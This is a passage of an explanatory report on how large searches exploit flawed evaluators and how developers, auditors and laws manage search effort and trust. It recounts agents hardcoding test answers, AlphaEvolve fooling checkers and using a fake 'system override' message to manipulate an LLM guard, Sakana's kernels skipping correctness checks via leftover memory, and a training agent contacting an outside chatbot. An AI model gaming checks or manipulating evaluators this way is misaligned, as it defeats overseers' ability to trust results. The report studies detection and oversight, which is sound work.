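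Nine of the problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accept only one of several valid answers. Codex wrote test answers directly into its code on four of those nine, compared with one of the other 145. An agent told to pass a test that no legitimate solution can pass can only fail or cheat, so a high exploit rate may mean that the test suite needs repair.

Using a held-out suite to choose among programs brings back the optimizer's curse. If ten programs would each pass 80% of all possible tests and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will, on average, pass about 86% of 93 held-out tests.

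### Cutting the reasoning short

Logs and judges can both miss a model that uses a shortcut and then writes a plausible solution to hide the shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, propose a test for this called TRACE, based on the idea that an exploit usually takes less reasoning than an honest solution.

1. Take an answer that earned the reward, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it.
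2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
3. Make the model answer immediately from each point, and record how often the answer earns the reward.
4. Plot that success rate against the share of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve.

If a model can earn the reward 90% of the time with a fifth of its reasoning, the rest probably contributed little, and the area is large. If the success rate stays near zero until the last fifth, the model seems to have needed its reasoning, and the area is small. Wang and colleagues flag an answer if its area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

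They tested TRACE on small Qwen models that they had trained to use planted loopholes. In one mathematics loophole, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. They compared TRACE with a larger model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of hacks found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When a single model had some questions with the loophole and some without, TRACE scored close to 1 in mathematics and the larger model about 0.7. In programming, the scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1. The length of the reasoning did not help identify hacking, because the hacking models wrote about as much as the honest ones.

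TRACE measures how much reasoning an answer needed, so it can also flag an honest answer to an easy question. It may miss exploits that take a lot of work, such as Codex's lookup table, which required compiling every visible test program and storing the results. TRACE also requires access to the model's reasoning and the ability to interrupt it, which an outside customer may not have.

### Does more reasoning effort mean more hacking?

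Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how much they think before and between actions. In a coding agent, this setting can also change how often the agent consults the evaluator. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that at higher effort, agents fixing bugs on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark increased checking, which includes running tests, more than any other kind of action. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), where agents improve machine-learning algorithms, raising Codex's effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its median number of evaluations in four hours from 4 to 16.

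Extra checks can catch honest mistakes, but they also give an agent more chances to learn what the tests reward. Reasoning effort may therefore combine search effort and exposure to the evaluator in one setting, much as N does in best-of-N. Whether more reasoning raises the rate of hacking is unclear. Harder tasks led to more exploits in Thaman's experiments, so more reasoning could reduce exploits by making honest solutions easier to find, but it could also help an agent find exploits.

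Neither Thaman nor Gabor and colleagues varied the effort setting for a given model. Anthropic reports in its summary of findings that Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, but this compares models, not effort levels.

A team could measure the effect by running the same tasks at each effort level, recording held-out scores and checking the logs for exploits. This is expensive when exploits are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 1% to 2%, the team would need about 2,300 runs at each of two levels, which would cost $23,000 to $230,000 at the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 runs per level, so it makes sense to start with hard tasks, where exploits are more common.

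## Case reports: large searches against automatic checkers

Measuring how often a search exploits its evaluator takes many runs, but one well-documented case can show how an exploit works and how people caught it. Some of the clearest cases come from mathematics, where an impossible score is easy to recognize.

### AlphaEvolve and the 67 problems

AlphaEvolve, built by Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs and separate code to score them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports trying it on 67 mathematical problems. Most ask for an object that maximizes or minimizes some quantity, such as an arrangement of equal-sized spheres in which as many as possible touch a central one.

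1. The user writes the evaluator and a few simple starting programs.
2. AlphaEvolve gives some of the better-scoring programs to the language model, along with any advice from the user.
3. The language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The higher-scoring programs become the basis of the next round.

In the usual setup, called search mode, each program is a search method. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and can test millions of objects before time runs out. An experiment may use thousands of programs, so the evaluator may score billions of objects. At that scale, even a random search would often hit a flaw that affects one object in 100 million. AlphaEvolve also builds on its high-scoring programs, so it can approach a flaw gradually.

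Users can raise search effort by running more programs, more parallel threads or longer searches. They cannot separately set how much the system trusts the evaluator, because the score alone decides which programs do well. Georgiev and colleagues therefore limited the damage from errors by improving the evaluator.

AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of the 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In 11 dimensions, for example, it raised the number of spheres known to fit around a central one from 592 to 593. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have reached any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two. Some results depended on hints from experts.

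### Points that were almost in the same place

Tao (2025) writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the team's checking code. One exploit involved Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

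The first evaluator accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same location.

A simple polygon shows why this works. Its eight vertices form two groups of four, a distance of 1 apart. Each group is a short, slightly curved column, with neighbouring vertices one millionth apart. The distances from any vertex to the four in the opposite group then differ by only a few trillionths. An evaluator with a tolerance of one ten-billionth would accept this polygon as a counterexample, although the distances aren't equal.

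Georgiev and colleagues repaired the evaluator by rescaling every polygon to the same overall size, measuring how far the four distances were from their average, and dividing this error by the square of the shortest side. Moving the vertices in each group ten times closer together makes the error about 100 times smaller, but because the side is squared, the divisor also becomes 100 times smaller and the score doesn't improve. With the repaired evaluator, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three other vertices at equal distances from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four.

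The repaired score still relies on approximate arithmetic, so a good score would have been a promising result that still needed proof. For the touching spheres, the team required a total overlap so small that a simple theorem guarantees an exact arrangement nearby. On another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that used ordinary computer arithmetic with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions.

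### Making errors count against the search

A second repair went further and made a false improvement impossible. The problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain, given the share of pairs of points that are directly linked. Mathematicians already know the exact answer, a curve that rises from no triangles to the maximum as that share rises from one half to 1.

AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath; smaller areas scored better. The measured area soon became smaller than the area under the true curve, which no valid solution can achieve.

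The mistake was to connect the points with straight lines. Suppose one network links half of all pairs and has no triangles, and another links two-thirds of all pairs and has 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between them, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum share of triangles is 11.9%, because the curve bulges upward there. AlphaEvolve had chosen its points so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

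The repaired evaluator uses two known facts: the minimum share of triangles can't fall as the share of links rises, and it can't rise more than three times as fast. These facts give an upper limit between any two points, and the evaluator scores the area under that limit. In the example, the value at the midpoint becomes 22.2%, which is too high, but the limit can never be too low. AlphaEvolve could now reduce the area only by finding better networks or spacing them better, and it converged to the correct curve.

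The team took the same approach to the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can be moved around a corner in a corridor. An evaluator that checks only certain moments can miss the sofa passing through a wall between those moments, so the team's evaluator counted only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout. For a three-dimensional sofa, this gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with the team's best estimate of 1.84. Even the lower bound exceeded the volume of the best earlier candidate, about 1.77.

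Making an evaluator conservative is a form of pessimism. The evaluator can undervalue a good object, but unlike with an adjustable penalty, more search can't turn its errors into false successes. This requires a proven limit on the error, which is available for the triangle and sofa problems but not for a reward model.

### Language models inside the evaluator

Two extra experiments used cheap language models as part of the evaluator, and these evaluators were harder to repair. In one, AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden function by questioning a model that had been given the function. The model was told never to reveal it, but some questions made it do so by accident, and the best programs quickly asked those questions. The team then restricted the answers to yes or no, which stopped the leak, but the model still gave many wrong answers.

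In the other experiment, three models played guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that wins the full prize every time if the guards follow the rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the models couldn't reliably answer its convoluted questions. After trying clearer wordings, AlphaEvolve raised the average to $110 with a message disguised as a system override that ordered the guard to tell the truth. The evaluator had underrated a correct solution, and the search raised the score by manipulating the evaluator.

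### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

A similar search produced a more public failure in February 2025. The Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

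Outside users tested the kernels within days. One measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle bug in the code, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. In a 22 February update, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company credited the user @main_horse with showing that the system had found a way to "cheat". It said the search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let a number of kernels avoid the correctness check.

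The kernels appear to have reused memory that still held earlier results. Suppose the evaluator runs the PyTorch version first and leaves the correct answer in a block of memory. If the new kernel then uses the same block for its output, it can return that answer without computing anything. This also makes it extremely fast, so the search favours it.

In a statement quoted by Bizety's *Cool Startup*, the company said it had since changed its evaluation and how it measures running times. Its page now presents *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which introduces robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions. The new system also uses language models to screen out incorrect kernels before testing them on a chip. According to the new abstract, the system's kernels outperform PyTorch in practical applications,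 but the abstract no longer gives a speedup of 10 to 100 times.

These changes may not be enough. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* warns that new exploits appear after the benchmark's developers fix the known ones, and that the new ones are often harder to detect. It advises inspecting high-scoring kernels and comparing their speeds with the limits of the hardware. For example, adding two lists of a billion four-byte numbers means moving 12 gigabytes of data. A chip that moves 3 terabytes a second needs at least 4 milliseconds for this, so a kernel that seems to finish in 0.1 milliseconds must be skipping work.

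### Why these cases don't give a rate

People noticed the triangle exploit and the CUDA exploit because the results were too good to be true. The same happened with the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, where irregular functions got impossibly high scores by exploiting the evaluator's method of numerical integration. An exploit that made a kernel look 10% faster might have gone unnoticed, so published cases probably overrepresent blatant exploits.

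The reports also don't show how often exploits occur. Sakana AI mentions "a number of cases" in its update without saying how many of its kernels were affected, and Georgiev and colleagues don't count the runs that ended in an exploit. Georgiev's team also improved its evaluators as it gained experience, so even a full count would mix results from early and late versions. Estimating a rate requires checking every run in a defined set, as Zhao and colleagues did for coding agents.

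A case report is still strong evidence that a particular weakness exists. After the polygon case, anyone who accepts approximate equality in a large search has a specific reason to test the evaluator on points that nearly coincide.

### Results that anyone can check

Some evaluators are reliable enough that a team can search as much as it likes. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the company's model Claude Fable.

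The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant of the map's matrix of partial derivatives is the same nonzero constant everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it.

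The counterexample is a map in three variables with a constant determinant but no inverse. A person or an algebra program can check it by expanding the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same point. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* checks it with a short piece of code. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) verifies it separately with the proof checker Isabelle. Terence Tao, who discusses the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

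If the evaluator accepts only correct answers, a larger search doesn't raise the risk of returning a wrong one, no matter how many candidates fail.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Few results are this easy to check, but a formal proof can give similar confidence in a much longer argument. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. The determinant of a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its *permanent* is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for computing the determinant of a large table. The new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the table's size.

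Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Anthropic's has about 73,000 lines in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's has about 440,000 lines, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). A small core program in Lean checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. A persuasive explanation can't make up for a missing step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof.

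Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people intended, as 凤凰网 points out. For example, VP contains polynomials that can be computed in few steps and whose degree, or highest power, is limited. VNP has the same degree limit. Suppose someone left the limit out of the formal definition of VP only. Squaring x 100 times in a row takes only 100 multiplications but raises x to a power with 31 digits. Polynomials like this would belong to the faulty VP but not to VNP, so the two classes would differ for a trivial reason. Lean would correctly accept a short proof that they differ, even though the proof had nothing to do with the permanent.

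People also have to check for extra assumptions. Lean lets users add axioms and has a placeholder for a missing proof. A standard command lists every axiom behind a theorem and reveals any use of the placeholder, but it doesn't list conditions written into the theorem itself. A theorem that begins "suppose this function has the following property" is useless if no function has that property.

These checks matter more when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. Faisal reports that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof. To check the meaning, reviewers need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are a small part of the 73,000 lines. They can also compare the definitions in the two companies' versions. If the companies wrote these separately, both would have to make the same mistake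 for the comparison to miss it.

Experts may trust a formal proof before making these checks. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof was correct, partly because there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". The proof addressed a problem that Yuen's own 2016 work had left open. That is reasonable as a first reaction, but a team running a large search can make the checks part of its procedure. People can write and review the statement before the search starts, let the system edit only the proof, and reject any result that uses unapproved axioms. The system can then try any number of proofs without being able to change the statement.

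## Documents: who sets search effort and trust in deployed systems

In research projects such as AlphaEvolve, one team writes the evaluator and also decides how long to search. In commercial language models, the customer usually chooses how much effort the model puts into each request. The developer has already chosen the reward models, tests and graders used to train the model, and decides which checks it must pass before release.

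### Effort levels in current products

Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting with five levels, from low to max. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models describes a similar setting with up to seven values, though each model accepts only some of them. The table gives the levels and defaults for six current models, including two from OpenAI's notes on its GPT-6 series.

| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
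| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate setting strictly limits the combined length of the reasoning and the reply. A request that doesn't specify an effort level runs one level lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, and Sonnet 5.5 does a different amount of thinking at each level than Sonnet 5 does. A company that tested the older model at high effort therefore has to repeat the tests on the newer one.

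Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 achieves most of its capability gain by the high effort level, and that gains above this level are uneven and depend on the task. The max level is slower and more expensive than xhigh, often for only a small gain. This guidance includes no scores, so customers have to measure the gain themselves. The choice of model can matter more than the effort level, since Fable 5 at lower effort often did better than earlier models at xhigh.

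OpenAI also offers a pro mode on its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models. This mode does more work per request and is independent of the effort level. OpenAI says it "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer", but doesn't explain there whether this means choosing among several attempts, or what would do the choosing. If pro mode does choose among attempts, a customer who switches to it also gives some evaluator more influence over the answer, with no way to limit that influence.

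### What the effort setting leaves out

Neither company mentions trust in an evaluator when describing its effort setting. Each setting controls how much work the model does, and no level makes the model give less weight to a test result or a grader's score.

The effort setting affects how often an agent checks its work. Anthropic notes that lower effort means fewer tool calls, and that Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a check in long agent tasks. Codex also ran fewer evaluations at low effort in *AI4AI-Bench*. A customer who lowers effort only to save money may therefore also reduce checking.

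The customer's effort setting changes how readily and how deeply a model reasons, but the model determines how long it reasons on each request. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude determines for each request whether to think, whatever the effort level. OpenAI's models likewise use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

Developers set much of a model's trust in the evaluator during training, when they decide which scores to reward. Customers can't undo the effects by choosing another level, even when a reward was a mistake, as with the Anthropic training tasks that rewarded guessing credentials. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz points to another such decision, training that exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. A model can learn to write reasoning that graders like, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence for anyone who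 later checks it for cheating.

Customers can also add their own evaluator. A company might sample 1,000 answers from Fable 5.2 and use its own reward model to pick one, or it might supply a test suite to a coding agent. The company then controls both search effort and trust in that evaluator, and the model's developer may not know about the selection.

### Leaving the settings to customers

Customers know how serious a mistake would be in their own work. A company that drafts advertising slogans can accept errors that a hospital can't, so no single setting suits both. Anthropic and OpenAI take this view of effort, and both tell customers to compare effort levels on their own tests. OpenAI recommends xhigh only where those tests show a clear benefit. Neither company's guidance on effort applies this argument to trust in the evaluator, so extending it that far is an inference.

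The main difficulty is that customers can't see most of what they would be setting, because they don't have the developer's graders or training logs. Many also have only a small set of tasks with known answers. Suppose a company tests five effort levels, each on a different set of 100 tasks, and the true success rate is 80% at every level. On average, the best of the five results will be about 85%, so the company may pay for an improvement that doesn't exist. Testing the winning level on new tasks would reveal this.

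Setting trust takes more data than comparing effort levels. The earlier example with β = 0.003 required about 950 graded answers, and few customers will grade that many, let alone for each kind of request.

### Leaving them to the developer

The developer has the graders and the logs, and it can both limit the influence of faults and repair them, for example by protecting the grader's files, as Thaman did. Customers can rarely make such changes to a model's training.

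Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends developer-led safety standards as a "race to the top" in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that a company that builds frontier models responsibly shows that it's possible, which raises the standard for the rest of the industry. His argument concerns safety policy in general, and applying it to evaluators is again an inference.

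Developers also gain from more search, because higher scores help sell a model. Whoever gains from more search should not certify the evaluator that produces the scores. This principle is an inference too, but it follows from the incentive to loosen cutoffs that Demski and Garrabrant describe.

Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate Amodei was replying to, objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Even if he is right, a rule that a developer can withdraw when it becomes burdensome gives customers limited protection.

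OpenAI partly separates these roles internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

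Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since begun to revise, the advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them. Those leaders are also responsible for the company's commercial results, so the board committee is the more independent check.

OpenAI also has a central system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room goes down, the frontier research models also stop.

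The 35 seconds are counted from when somebody gives the order, and deciding to give it can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

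A halt order limits search effort because it ends the search. None of the controls in the news report limits how far a reward model's score may influence training. That omission matters because OpenAI's own searches can be very large. One of the company's reasons for stricter controls during research is that it sometimes uses much bigger setups than it offers the public, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

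OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, comes closer to addressing trust in the evaluator. OpenAI writes that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for high scores, so this documentation would be a sensible place to record an evaluator's known errors and its results on a held-out suite. OpenAI says it is still working toward full safety cases, which are complete, evidence-based arguments about risk.

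### Bringing in outside auditors

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. A passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Developers choose the graders used during training, so evaluators with this access could examine those choices.

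Gyges doesn't think METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can play this role at Anthropic. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

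METR's published reviews show what an outside check can achieve under different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

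The review, published on 20 October, covers Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

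They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is a problem with the evaluator, because a test is informative only if its result would change when the risk does. Suppose a test reports low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. After the test reports low risk, someone who initially thought low and high risk equally likely should be only 54% confident that the risk is low.

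For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had far more access, including to extensive private data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relied on the same access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with the company in public, even though readers can't check most of the evidence behind the assessment. Better access improves an auditor's judgment, but it can also make the public more dependent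 on the auditor.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since expanded outside access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from October six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Its protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

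Removing the veto addresses part of Gyges's objection, but the developers still decide whether to give the evaluators access. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, could also have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but according to Mowshowitz it hadn't done so.

METR's October review dealt with catastrophic risk, so it does not replace an audit of the evaluators behind ordinary answers. An auditor of those evaluators would need held-out tests and, because of the limit Gui and colleagues proved, would have to state the largest search the results cover. An audit at high effort with one answer per request would therefore not cover a customer who draws 1,000 answers and keeps the top-scoring one.

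### Letting the system decide

Anthropic and OpenAI already let their models adjust how long they reason. The case for this is strong, because requests vary in difficulty and a customer can't set the level by hand for each of a million requests. A poor choice by the model usually wastes money or gives a weaker answer, and the customer can change the effort level.

Letting a system decide how far to trust its own evaluator is riskier. If it loosens the limit whenever the scores look good, it will sometimes do so because the evaluator has made an error. Zhao and colleagues found that self-review is unreliable too.

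Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. The review can be useful as an extra opinion because a model may notice gaps that people missed. But a misaligned model might have a reason to approve a flawed assessment, and even an aligned model may share blind spots with the models it is judging. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

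A system can safely adjust its own trust setting if it uses measurements that it can't influence, as trust-region methods do. People still have to choose the measurement and the rule for adjusting trust. In research on AI control, how much work to draw from a capable model and how far to trust it are also separate decisions.

### What the law requires

Outside checks on AI developers are mostly voluntary, but Illinois will soon require some. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year, starting in 2028. Those developers will then no longer be able to avoid audits by ending a voluntary agreement. Whether auditors examine the reward models and test suites will depend on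 what the audit covers and whether they get access.

The European Union's AI Act addresses people's trust in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system.

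Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already fall under EU safety rules. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 14's provision on over-reliance covers a person's trust in a system's output, but not how far the system may rely on a reward model to choose that output. If a hiring tool writes 1,000 assessments of an applicant and shows the recruiter only the one its evaluator scored highest, the recruiter can be alert to automation bias and still not know that the tool wrote the others. To judge how much to rely on the assessment, the recruiter would need to know how many the tool wrote, what chose among them, and how well that evaluator performed on cases with known outcomes.
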